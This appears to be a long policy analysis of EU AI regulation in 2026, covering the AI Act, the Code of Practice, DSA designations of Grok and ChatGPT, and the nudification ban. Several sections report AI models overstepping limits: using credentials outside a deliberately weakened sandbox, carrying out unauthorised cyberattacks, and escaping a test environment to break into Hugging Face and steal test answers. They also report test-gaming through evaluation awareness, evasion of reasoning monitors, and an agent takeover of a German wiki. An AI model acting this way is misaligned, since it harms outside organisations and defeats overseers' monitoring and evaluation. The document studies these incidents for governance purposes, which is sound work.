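The day after the launch, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely while its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment at release. OpenAI also says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The seven-week gap fits that claim, but it also shows how quickly a company can go from a failed model to an acceptable one when it sets the standard itself.

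### Anthropic's sandbox tests of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's November launch of Claude Mythos 5.2 came with more informative numbers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. Part of the evidence came from tests in a sandbox, a computing environment where a model can work without affecting anything outside it.

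Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. With a secure one, a model that tried to get out would fail, and a good score might reflect the quality of the barrier. With a weak one, the model can reach things outside, so the test measures whether it leaves them alone. Anthropic counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
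|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be noise in any test of reasonable size. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is almost meaningless, because Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 scenarios per model for a gap that small to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

These figures are most useful for comparing models in the same test, and even that assumes the models treat the test in the same way. They are not forecasts of how often the model will break rules in real use. Real systems should be better protected than the weakened sandbox, which makes the test harsher than reality, but customers will give the model tasks that Anthropic didn't think of. A rate of 3.1% would be alarming for an agent with access to a hospital's records.

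### Models that suspect a test

Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

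A driving examiner faces a similar difficulty. Most people drive carefully with an examiner in the car, so a clean test proves that they can follow the rules but reveals less about how they drive alone. The effect on a model's test results can be written as a simple formula:

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here, s is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, a is how often it misbehaves in those cases, and b is how often it misbehaves in the rest. If users' tasks do not make the model suspicious, the rate of misbehavior in real use is closer to b. For a given measured rate, b is highest if the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, in which case b equals the measured rate divided by (1 − s).

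A low measured rate can rule out little when a model is suspicious nearly all the time. With a measured rate of 3.1% and suspicion in 20% of cases, b could be at most 3.1% ÷ 0.8, or about 3.9%, so the test would be a fairly good guide. With suspicion in 96% of cases, b could be anywhere from zero to 3.1% ÷ 0.04, or 77.5%. These figures combine Anthropic's sandbox result with the rate of suspicion from a different British test, so they are not an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

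The true figure is unlikely to be near 77.5%. A model that considers whether a task might be a test doesn't necessarily believe that it is, and the suspicion may not change its behaviour. If Opus 5.5 was less suspicious in the sandbox too, its similar score of 3.3% offers modest reassurance that a Claude model can score well without suspecting a test so often. If Mythos 5.2 is equally suspicious when it works for real customers, its good behaviour might also carry over to them.

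A test can also exaggerate the danger if a model attacks a target because it believes the target is fake. GPT-6 Astra often appeared to know that it was in a simulation when it carried out the unauthorised attacks described above. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning. He wrote that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets it had stated were real.

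The problem affects both companies. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of knowing it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to discover that it suspects a test, so if the reasoning becomes a less reliable record, finding few stated suspicions will be less reassuring.

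More realistic tests should help, but a developer can't easily make one that a very capable model won't suspect of being a test. The alternative is to watch models doing real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. Internal use gives the model real tasks, but it also exposes the company's own systems, and sometimes other people's, to a model that has not yet passed its assessment. It works only if the monitoring catches what goes wrong.

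### METR's check on an earlier Anthropic report

Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2 itself, but METR, an outside group that also wrote the template for safety frameworks, had recently examined how Anthropic reaches such ratings. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. The review predates Mythos 5.2 and does not cover it.

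METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that a higher risk would have been detected.

METR agreed with the low rating in July because it considered the model too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its tendencies. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so for Mythos 5.2 Anthropic would have to rely more on evidence about alignment and safeguards, which METR found inadequate. The July rating is therefore poor evidence for a low rating in November, although the sandbox results provide some new evidence about behaviour.

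Access to examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Who counts as an independent evaluator

The Code normally requires outside evaluators to test a systemic-risk model before release, but it gives only general standards for choosing them. In 2026 the AI Office began to make these standards more precise. At an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July, it presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the discussion, and the AI Office followed the workshop with a written report on 21 October.

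The proposal uses the same broad standards of expertise and independence as the Code. Participants generally welcomed it but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence.

Financial independence is probably the hardest to score, because few organisations can test the most advanced models and their obvious customers are the companies that make those models. An evaluator may earn only a tenth of its income from one developer and still depend on that developer for early access to the models it tests. Strict scoring could disqualify many of the most experienced evaluators, making it easier for a provider to say that it had searched and found nobody qualified. The AI Office's report gives only its current views, which may change.

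The second strand of the work concerns how much evaluators can see. On 27 November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which independent evaluators get "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. An ordinary outside evaluator might test a nearly finished model for a few weeks, while an embedded one could also look at training data, incident records and logs of how the company's own staff use the model.

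This would help with the problem of suspicious models, since the logs record real work. METR has already done something similar at OpenAI. As it reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks with deep access to the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found gaps that ordinary tests of the finished model would probably not have revealed, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

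Closer access carries risks, because evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to share its assumptions or hope to work there. The AI Office therefore asks whether evaluators should rotate, and whether they should have to wait before taking certain jobs. It also asks what they may publish, on what grounds a company may delay or black out their findings, and whether they should disclose if the missing material affects their conclusions. METR's experience with Anthropic's withheld examples suggests that this disclosure should be mandatory. Otherwise, a company could remove the most damaging evidence and leave readers with a conclusion that the remaining pages seem to support.

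### Whether EU law affected the decisions

There appears to be no public evidence that EU law influenced either decision. Jain attributed the cancellation to OpenAI's own "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", and the public accounts of Anthropic's low rating also describe it as the company's judgement.

EU law did shape some of the background paperwork. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. The framework covers loss of control, among other risks, which could plausibly include a model that exceeds its authority and misreports its actions. But it leaves the older Preparedness Framework in place as the company's own approach, including where that approach goes further than the law. So OpenAI could have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra under its internal standards without considering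 the EU.

The lack of public evidence is at most weak evidence that the AI Office played no part, because Model Reports are confidential and the Office prefers to begin with informal questions. It may have asked either company about its tests without the public knowing. The full report for GPT-6.2 Astra might not have been submitted yet. It is due on 8 December if OpenAI launched the model in the EU on 17 November and the AI Office allowed the maximum delay.

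The law also imposed few requirements specific to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI never placed the model on the market, so the company did not have to send the AI Office a report justifying its release. If the model shares a pre-training run with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, the Commission would probably regard them all as versions of one model. What the press reported as the cancellation of a model would then legally be a decision to withhold an update.

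Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. In the EU, the Commission can assess a model and act against it but does not approve releases, so OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October if it had judged the model good enough.

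## Grok and ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act classifies a chatbot by its intended purpose, and classifies the model behind it mainly by training compute. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, uses a service's number of users to decide whether its heaviest duties apply. Grok came under those duties because X, Elon Musk's social network, already had them when it added the chatbot to its service. ChatGPT qualified through its own number of users, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission made it the first chatbot designated in its own right.

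### The 45 million threshold and Article 34

The Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" once it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which Euronews (2026) equates to roughly one in ten residents. Providers count their own users. By the end of August 2026, the Commission had designated 28 services, including Google Search, WhatsApp, Wikipedia and the clothing retailer Zalando. Designation does not imply wrongdoing, and a service can lose the status if its audience shrinks.

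Article 34 requires the provider of a very large service to identify and analyse the systemic risks that arise from the service's design, functioning or use in the EU. They fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and media freedom
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

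The first assessment is due four months after the Commission notifies the provider of the designation, and the provider must repeat it at least once a year. The provider must also assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The DSA doesn't define "critical", so the provider has to judge a feature's likely impact before it has done the assessment. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's percentage for most breaches.

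In November 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how its recommendations could draw users into long runs of similar videos about sadness or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Such a run can be a risk even if every video in it is legal. A provider therefore has to examine how its own design affects people, as well as what users upload. This matters even more for a chatbot, which writes most of the content itself.

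### Grok's images and the missing risk assessment

X has offered Grok's functions since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users can generate text and images with it and get background on other people's posts. In late 2025 and early 2026, they could also give Grok a photograph of a real person and, with a short prompt, get an image of that person undressed. The targets were often women and children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse from research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

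The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two possible failures. X may not have diligently assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, including illegal images, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. It may also have deployed features with a critical impact on its risks without first carrying out a separate assessment and sending the Commission a report on it. The second failure would be a breach even if X had since blocked every illegal image, because the duty applies before launch.

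Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has produced mentions Grok. X could have assessed Grok in a separate report to the Commission that outsiders haven't seen, but it is hard to explain why it would then have left the assessment out of its annual reports.

X might answer that Grok is a different product. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues that it is either part of X's service or a "related system", and that Article 34 covers both. The argument is convincing for the Grok that people used within X, where the images also spread. It is less obvious for a version used outside X, but the Commission's investigation concerns only the features deployed on X.

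The reports also show that a company can assess a risk and still overlook some of the people exposed to it. X acknowledged that child abuse material was a "highly adversarial area", but judged its controls adequate and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". It treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to the network. Those measures don't protect a child whose photograph a stranger uploads, since the child can be harmed without having an account.

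Grok's safety team was also too small for the size of the service. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that the team had two or three people for most of 2025. By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year.

The Commission's Grok case was still open in early December 2026, with no legal deadline, and the Commission does not appear to have published preliminary findings. The nearest comparison is its case against the shopping platform Temu, which also concerned a poor risk assessment. According to PPC Land (2026), the Commission opened that case in October 2024, issued preliminary findings nine months later and fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, 19 months after opening the case. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come around August 2027, but the Grok case appears to be moving more slowly, since it has already lasted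 more than ten months without preliminary findings.

The delay is awkward for the Commission because this should be one of its easier cases. Vergnolle points out that child abuse images are clearly illegal, unlike disinformation, and asks what the Commission can achieve on contested content if it fails here. The US government is also pressing the EU to enforce the DSA less strictly.

### The ban on sexual image generators

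The AI Act's ninth prohibition, which the Digital Omnibus added and which took effect on 2 December 2026, addresses the same kind of image more directly. It covers systems that produce lifelike images, video or audio of a recognisable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, reports that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

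A chatbot cannot reliably verify whether the person in an uploaded photograph has consented to being shown undressed. The simplest safeguard for a general image generator is therefore to refuse to undress any recognisable person. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of technical safeguards that providers can use.

Grok is a general-purpose tool, so the relevant part of the ban covers systems without adequate safeguards. The ban does not apply retroactively, but Grok as it worked in January 2026 would almost certainly have broken it, since huge numbers of people got such images with ordinary requests. Whether the current version breaks the ban depends on how well its safeguards work.

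Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones. That is a fair criticism of the Grok case, but the ban also covers systems outside the DSA's top tier. A website that only undresses people in photographs may have a few hundred thousand users, far below the 45 million threshold, so its operator would not have to write an Article 34 assessment, but the ban would still apply. The authorities also don't have to argue about whether the company's assessment was diligent, because they can test what the system produces.

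Enforcement has barely started. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but many of these sites will probably ignore it until someone cuts them off. The Commission has started with companies that can do so. It demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they stop such apps from spreading on their services, as *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports. It is also consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers have to comply before they know exactly what the Commission considers adequate.

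### Why the Commission called ChatGPT a search engine

ChatGPT is not part of a larger platform, so it had to be classified on its own. A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it could send users to websites. The source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok.

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* classifies ChatGPT as an online search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that answers people's prompts, "including by searching the web". It classifies Reddit and the gaming service Roblox, designated the same day, as platforms because their users spread content to the public through them.

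The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Tobias Mast, a media law researcher, notes in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026) that the results may appear "in any format", so a written answer can qualify as well as a list of links. Mast considers the classification defensible, especially since many people use ChatGPT as a search engine, and expects other chatbots with similar functions to follow once they have enough users. OpenAI did not contest the classification. Its transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

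ChatGPT fits the online platform category less well, because a platform stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public, whereas most of what ChatGPT produces comes from OpenAI's model and goes to one person. Custom versions of ChatGPT, which users can build and share, are closer to a platform, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many people in the EU use them.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, adds a legal reason for avoiding the platform label. Platforms have a "safe harbour", which means they are generally not liable for illegal content that other people upload until they know about it. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were other people's content. That would have given OpenAI's lawyers a useful argument, although the label alone would not have protected the company, because the safe harbour depends on who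 supplied the content.

The law professor Joan Barata raised a more basic objection in October 2025, telling Tech Policy Press that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the DSA's three main kinds of service, which transmit, temporarily store or host information from others. Mast agrees that some rules fit badly, since even ordinary search engines were a special case in a law about other people's content. But the DSA defines a search engine by what it does for its users, so ChatGPT qualifies whenever it searches the web.

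### The user figures

OpenAI reported 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU in October 2025. By the time of the designation, the figure was 159.1 million, an average for the six months to March 2026. That is three and a half times the threshold. Microsoft's Bing had 119 million users and Google Search had 364 million.

PPC Land points out that the companies calculated these numbers themselves and that the Commission publishes them without endorsing their methods. This hardly matters for ChatGPT, because OpenAI would have had to overstate its users more than threefold for the true number to be below the 45 million threshold. It could matter for a smaller chatbot, because the company first decides which conversations count as searches, and a narrow definition could keep it under the threshold for a long time.

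### What OpenAI has to deliver by January 2027

The four months run out in January 2027. By then OpenAI must have its first risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks it finds. It also has to:

- offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling users
- publish a searchable collection of the advertisements it shows
- give approved researchers access to internal data
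- report on its content moderation twice a year
- submit to an independent audit every year

Lawmakers wrote these duties with feeds and lists of links in mind. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, suggests that OpenAI could meet the profiling rule by letting users switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. But a single conversation may reveal somebody's job, health worries and politics, and the chatbot uses all of it to choose what to say next. A chatbot that ignored those details would often be useless, so a sensible rule would probably have to let ChatGPT use them within a conversation but stop OpenAI from carrying them over to the next.

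Advertising raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August, a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations they want their advertisements to appear beside. If OpenAI had to publish these hints, anyone could check whether a company had asked to advertise beside conversations about, say, symptoms of depression. The DSA requires disclosure of the main criteria for targeting particular groups of people, and Olaizola Rosenblat expects that OpenAI may resist by arguing that a topic of conversation is not a group of people. That distinction is weak, because the people discussing symptoms of depression at a given moment are a vulnerable group.

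The DSA may give researchers less data about ChatGPT than about X. It gives them a right to data that is publicly accessible on a service, so they can study images that Grok's users post on X. Conversations with ChatGPT are mostly private, so researchers will depend on the slower procedure for approved access to internal data. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests that the national regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

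### How the assessment differs from the AI Act's

OpenAI now has to assess systemic risk under two laws that use the term differently. The table's right-hand column includes the Code of Practice.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 45 million monthly users in the EU, followed by designation | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or a Commission decision |
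| Risks covered | Illegal content, fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public security, minors, health and well-being | Large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, with weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation always included |
| Timing | Within four months of notification, then yearly, and before critical new features | Before release, with later updates |
| Outside audit | Yearly audit of compliance by a firm that the provider chooses and pays | Tests of the model by independent evaluators before release, with exceptions |
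| Publication | Risk and audit reports, minus confidential parts | Full report to the AI Office only; a public summary if needed to assess or reduce risk |

The timing of the DSA's assessment is its main weakness as a check before release. ChatGPT had been available for almost four years when the Commission designated it, so its first Article 34 assessment will cover a product that much of Europe already uses. Features launched later need an assessment in advance only if they are likely to have a critical impact. An image editor that accepts photographs of real people should qualify after what happened with Grok. It is less clear whether replacing the model behind ChatGPT counts as launching a feature, even though a new model can change every answer.

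An external evaluator under the Code attacks a model to find out what it can do, while an external auditor under the DSA examines whether the company has met its duties, including its duty to assess risks diligently. The DSA bars auditors that have recently sold the company other services related to the audit, and no auditor may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. But the company still selects and pays its auditor, so a firm that hopes to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient.

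The DSA's publication rules are clearly better for outsiders, though slow. A provider must publish its risk report within three months of receiving the audit report, and the first audit can take up to a year. OpenAI's January 2027 assessment might therefore stay unpublished until spring 2028, when ChatGPT will probably run on quite different models.

The two assessments can also partly replace each other. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a provider whose model is part of a very large platform or search engine should normally count as having met the corresponding AI Act duties if it follows the DSA's risk rules, except where there are significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI could plausibly rely on this for risks to elections, but an assessment of a search engine would not show whether the model can help build a biological weapon. Mast suggests a practical division in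 which the AI Act deals with risks at the level of the model and the DSA with the service as people use it.

### The case for regulating by reach

Grok is the best argument for counting users when assessing a model's risk. The ability to digitally undress people in photographs is not specific to the most advanced models, since small websites offer it too. Neither training compute nor scores on cyberattack tests would have predicted the harm. It became widespread because X offered the tool to an enormous audience and gave them a place to share the results.

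The same reasoning applies to rare errors. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's search users in the EU got a seriously harmful answer each month, that would be about 16,000 people. A company that looked only at the error rate might reasonably call it low.

Designation under the DSA, which is based on user numbers, also covers harms that the Code of Practice mostly leaves aside, such as discrimination and damage to children's mental health. Before ChatGPT was designated, Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface said that OpenAI already had to manage risks under the AI Act, "but the DSA could widen the scope" (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026).

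The number of users is a poor guide to other dangers. One determined user could cause harm with a model that helps make a pathogen, and a company could sell such a model to a few hundred laboratories without coming near 45 million users. A new chatbot can also grow to that size before anyone has to assess it under Article 34. The user threshold therefore works well alongside the AI Act's tiers, but it would be dangerous to use it in place of them.

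### Whether the designation covers conversation

The main objection to ChatGPT's designation is that it may not cover most of what people do with the product. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election. Asking ChatGPT for the candidates' names should fall under the DSA, but discussing whom to vote for may not, although misinformation could do more damage in that discussion. According to MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission before the designation whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps.

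Earlier designations give the critics some support. The Commission designated WhatsApp because of Channels, its feature for broadcasting to followers, and Snapchat because of its social network, not its private messages. If ChatGPT counts as a search engine only when it searches, a teenager's long conversation about self-harm would fall outside the tier if it involved no search, even though Article 34 lists risks to minors and to mental well-being.

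Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment under Article 34 could extend to ChatGPT's chat function, because the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions and the article covers a service's "related systems". Even on a narrower reading, they argue, OpenAI would have to examine how it designed and trained the model, because that affects which sources ChatGPT selects and what it says about them.

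The broader reading is better. WhatsApp's users know whether they are reading a channel or writing to a friend, but ChatGPT's users type everything into the same box, and the system determines automatically when to search. One conversation can switch several times between answers that use search and answers that don't. The narrow reading would also, perversely, cover an answer about voting rules that ChatGPT took from an official website but not one it produced from its training data, even though the latter is more likely to be out of date.

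The Commission has not settled the matter publicly. In its announcement, it claims powers to investigate ChatGPT's functions and "where applicable, any related system", which leaves room for the broader reading without committing to it. The decision itself was still unpublished two days later, when Mast commented on it. OpenAI will have to take a position in its first assessment, and if it leaves out conversation, as X left out Grok, the Commission will have to decide whether to object.

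## The Hugging Face break-in and the AI Office's first use of its powers

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. One of the models was unreleased and the test was internal, so it was unclear whether the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models applied. Twelve days after the disclosure, the AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties.

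### The break-in and its disclosure

Hugging Face reported in mid-July that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. It had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and had left out the filters it uses in its products, because refusals and filters would have hidden the models' full ability. The models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

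According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agent obtained administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have rewritten the company's private code. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had altered any public models or datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI later found that the models had also entered an account on each of four other services. The known damage was modest, but an agent with that access could have caused far more.

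OpenAI had some warning before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the technical report the company published in August. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep, gives more detail, based on a conference talk by two OpenAI employees. Küsters writes that OpenAI's monitoring missed earlier rule-breaking by the models inside the company's own network, and that staff discovered it about two months later because of an unrelated outage. They closed the gaps, but a model that was still running resumed the behaviour within two days, and this eventually led to the break-in.

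On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The EU has since asked questions about both companies.

### Whether the models were on the EU market

Two OpenAI models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) describes as OpenAI's latest publicly available model at the time of the disclosure. The other was a more capable, unreleased model that OpenAI calls an internal research prototype it never intended to release. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident.

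The prototype was therefore not on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol very probably was by 21 July, because OpenAI normally offers its main models in Europe, but there is no official confirmation. The Commission declined to say in September which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is also unclear whether OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol when the tests began.

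The version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test had fewer safeguards than the one customers used. That probably makes no legal difference, because both versions would count as one model under the Commission's guidelines.

### What the Act covers before release

OpenAI has a good argument from the Act's wording that the prototype was exempt. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, which is almost exactly how OpenAI describes the prototype.

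Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. A laboratory test that goes wrong doesn't fit this definition, even if the models attack real systems, as they did here.

Other parts of the Act imply that some duties begin well before release, such as the duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model that is still in development. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and under Recital 114, providers should take appropriate measures throughout the model's lifecycle. These provisions would achieve little if providers could ignore all risks until release.

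The Commission's guidelines partly reconcile the two sets of provisions. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts at the large pre-training run, and any later version the provider makes, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Once a company has released one version, it can hardly claim that its work on the next takes place before the model reaches the market. A prototype with its own pre-training run would still be a separate model.

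| Model in the test | Whether the exemption for pre-market testing applies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already released it | Probably not, because the testing took place after release |
| The prototype, if it shared a pre-training run with a released model | Probably not, under the Commission's guidelines |
| The prototype, if it had its own pre-training run | Probably yes |

OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the prototype had its own pre-training run.

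The Commission could also argue that OpenAI placed the prototype on the market by using it internally, because even internal use can count if it affects people's rights. The break-in did affect outsiders, but OpenAI was testing the prototype, not using it to run its business. And the exception for research would have very little effect if it stopped applying whenever an outsider was harmed.

A company therefore has to assess the risks of a dangerous model it sells, but may not have to if it builds the same model for research and never releases it. The model's capabilities are the same in both cases, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that an unreleased model can still harm other people.

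### Where the lawyers disagree

The Commission is reportedly considering a theory that avoids part of this problem. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the inadequate assessment would be the legal breach, and the break-in would be evidence of it.

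Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act applied, because both companies' incidents happened during testing. Küsters also thinks the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, since Article 2(8) exempts pre-market testing and the duty to report incidents applies to models on the market.

Küsters argues convincingly about the prototype, but treats the case as though only an unreleased model was involved. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol was involved too. If that model was already on the market, OpenAI had to assess its systemic risks, including loss of control and cyber offence, and the exemption for testing before release would not excuse a poor assessment. OpenAI could reply that the prototype did most of the damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company named the prototype as chiefly responsible.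 The Commission would then have to show what GPT-5.6 Sol contributed, which it can probably learn only from OpenAI's logs.

Two further defences concern dates. If GPT-5.6 Sol came from the pre-training run of a model released before 2 August 2025, OpenAI might have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also could not fine anyone for breaking the model rules until 2 August 2026, after the break-in, so a fine for conduct in July would be open to challenge in court. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August.

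The companies' nationality matters much less. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web. But Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level, and Hugging Face is an American company. That helps explain why the Commission has asked whether the incidents affected any EU-based organisations.

### The duty to report serious incidents

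Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious harm to property, and does not list break-ins. The AI Office could argue that the damage to Hugging Face's systems was serious harm to property, but Hugging Face repaired the systems, and the public accounts give no figure for its losses.

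The Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines and explicitly covers cyberattacks. The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model led to, or probably led to, and is counted from the day the company learns its model was involved.

| Consequence | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own parameters out of the company | 5 days |
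| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A signatory then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the Code applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have had five days to report it after connecting the attack with its models. But the Code only explains how to meet Article 55, so it doesn't settle whether the article covers a test of an unreleased model.

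The Code also uses the category of near misses, which the Act doesn't contain. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that a signatory doesn't have to report near misses as serious incidents, but they can require it to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report. The earlier rule-breaking inside OpenAI's network looks like a near miss. Under the Code, a company that takes near misses seriously would have reconsidered its safeguards before the models reached anyone else.

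### The German wiki

OpenAI has since filed at least one formal report. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report. AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as telling reporters, "We have seen many losses of control recently."

Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to file the report. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and the agents that filled an abandoned website with chatter did no obvious serious harm to property. After a summer of criticism, OpenAI may have preferred to report too much. The Code makes this easier by stating that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing".

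The case also shows a weakness in any deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident. A provider with poor monitoring learns of incidents late, so its time to report starts late too. According to The Next Web, outside researchers discovered what the agents were doing on the wiki. Reuters has reported that OpenAI's leaders then knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but did not say when it arrived or which article it was filed under, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was on time.

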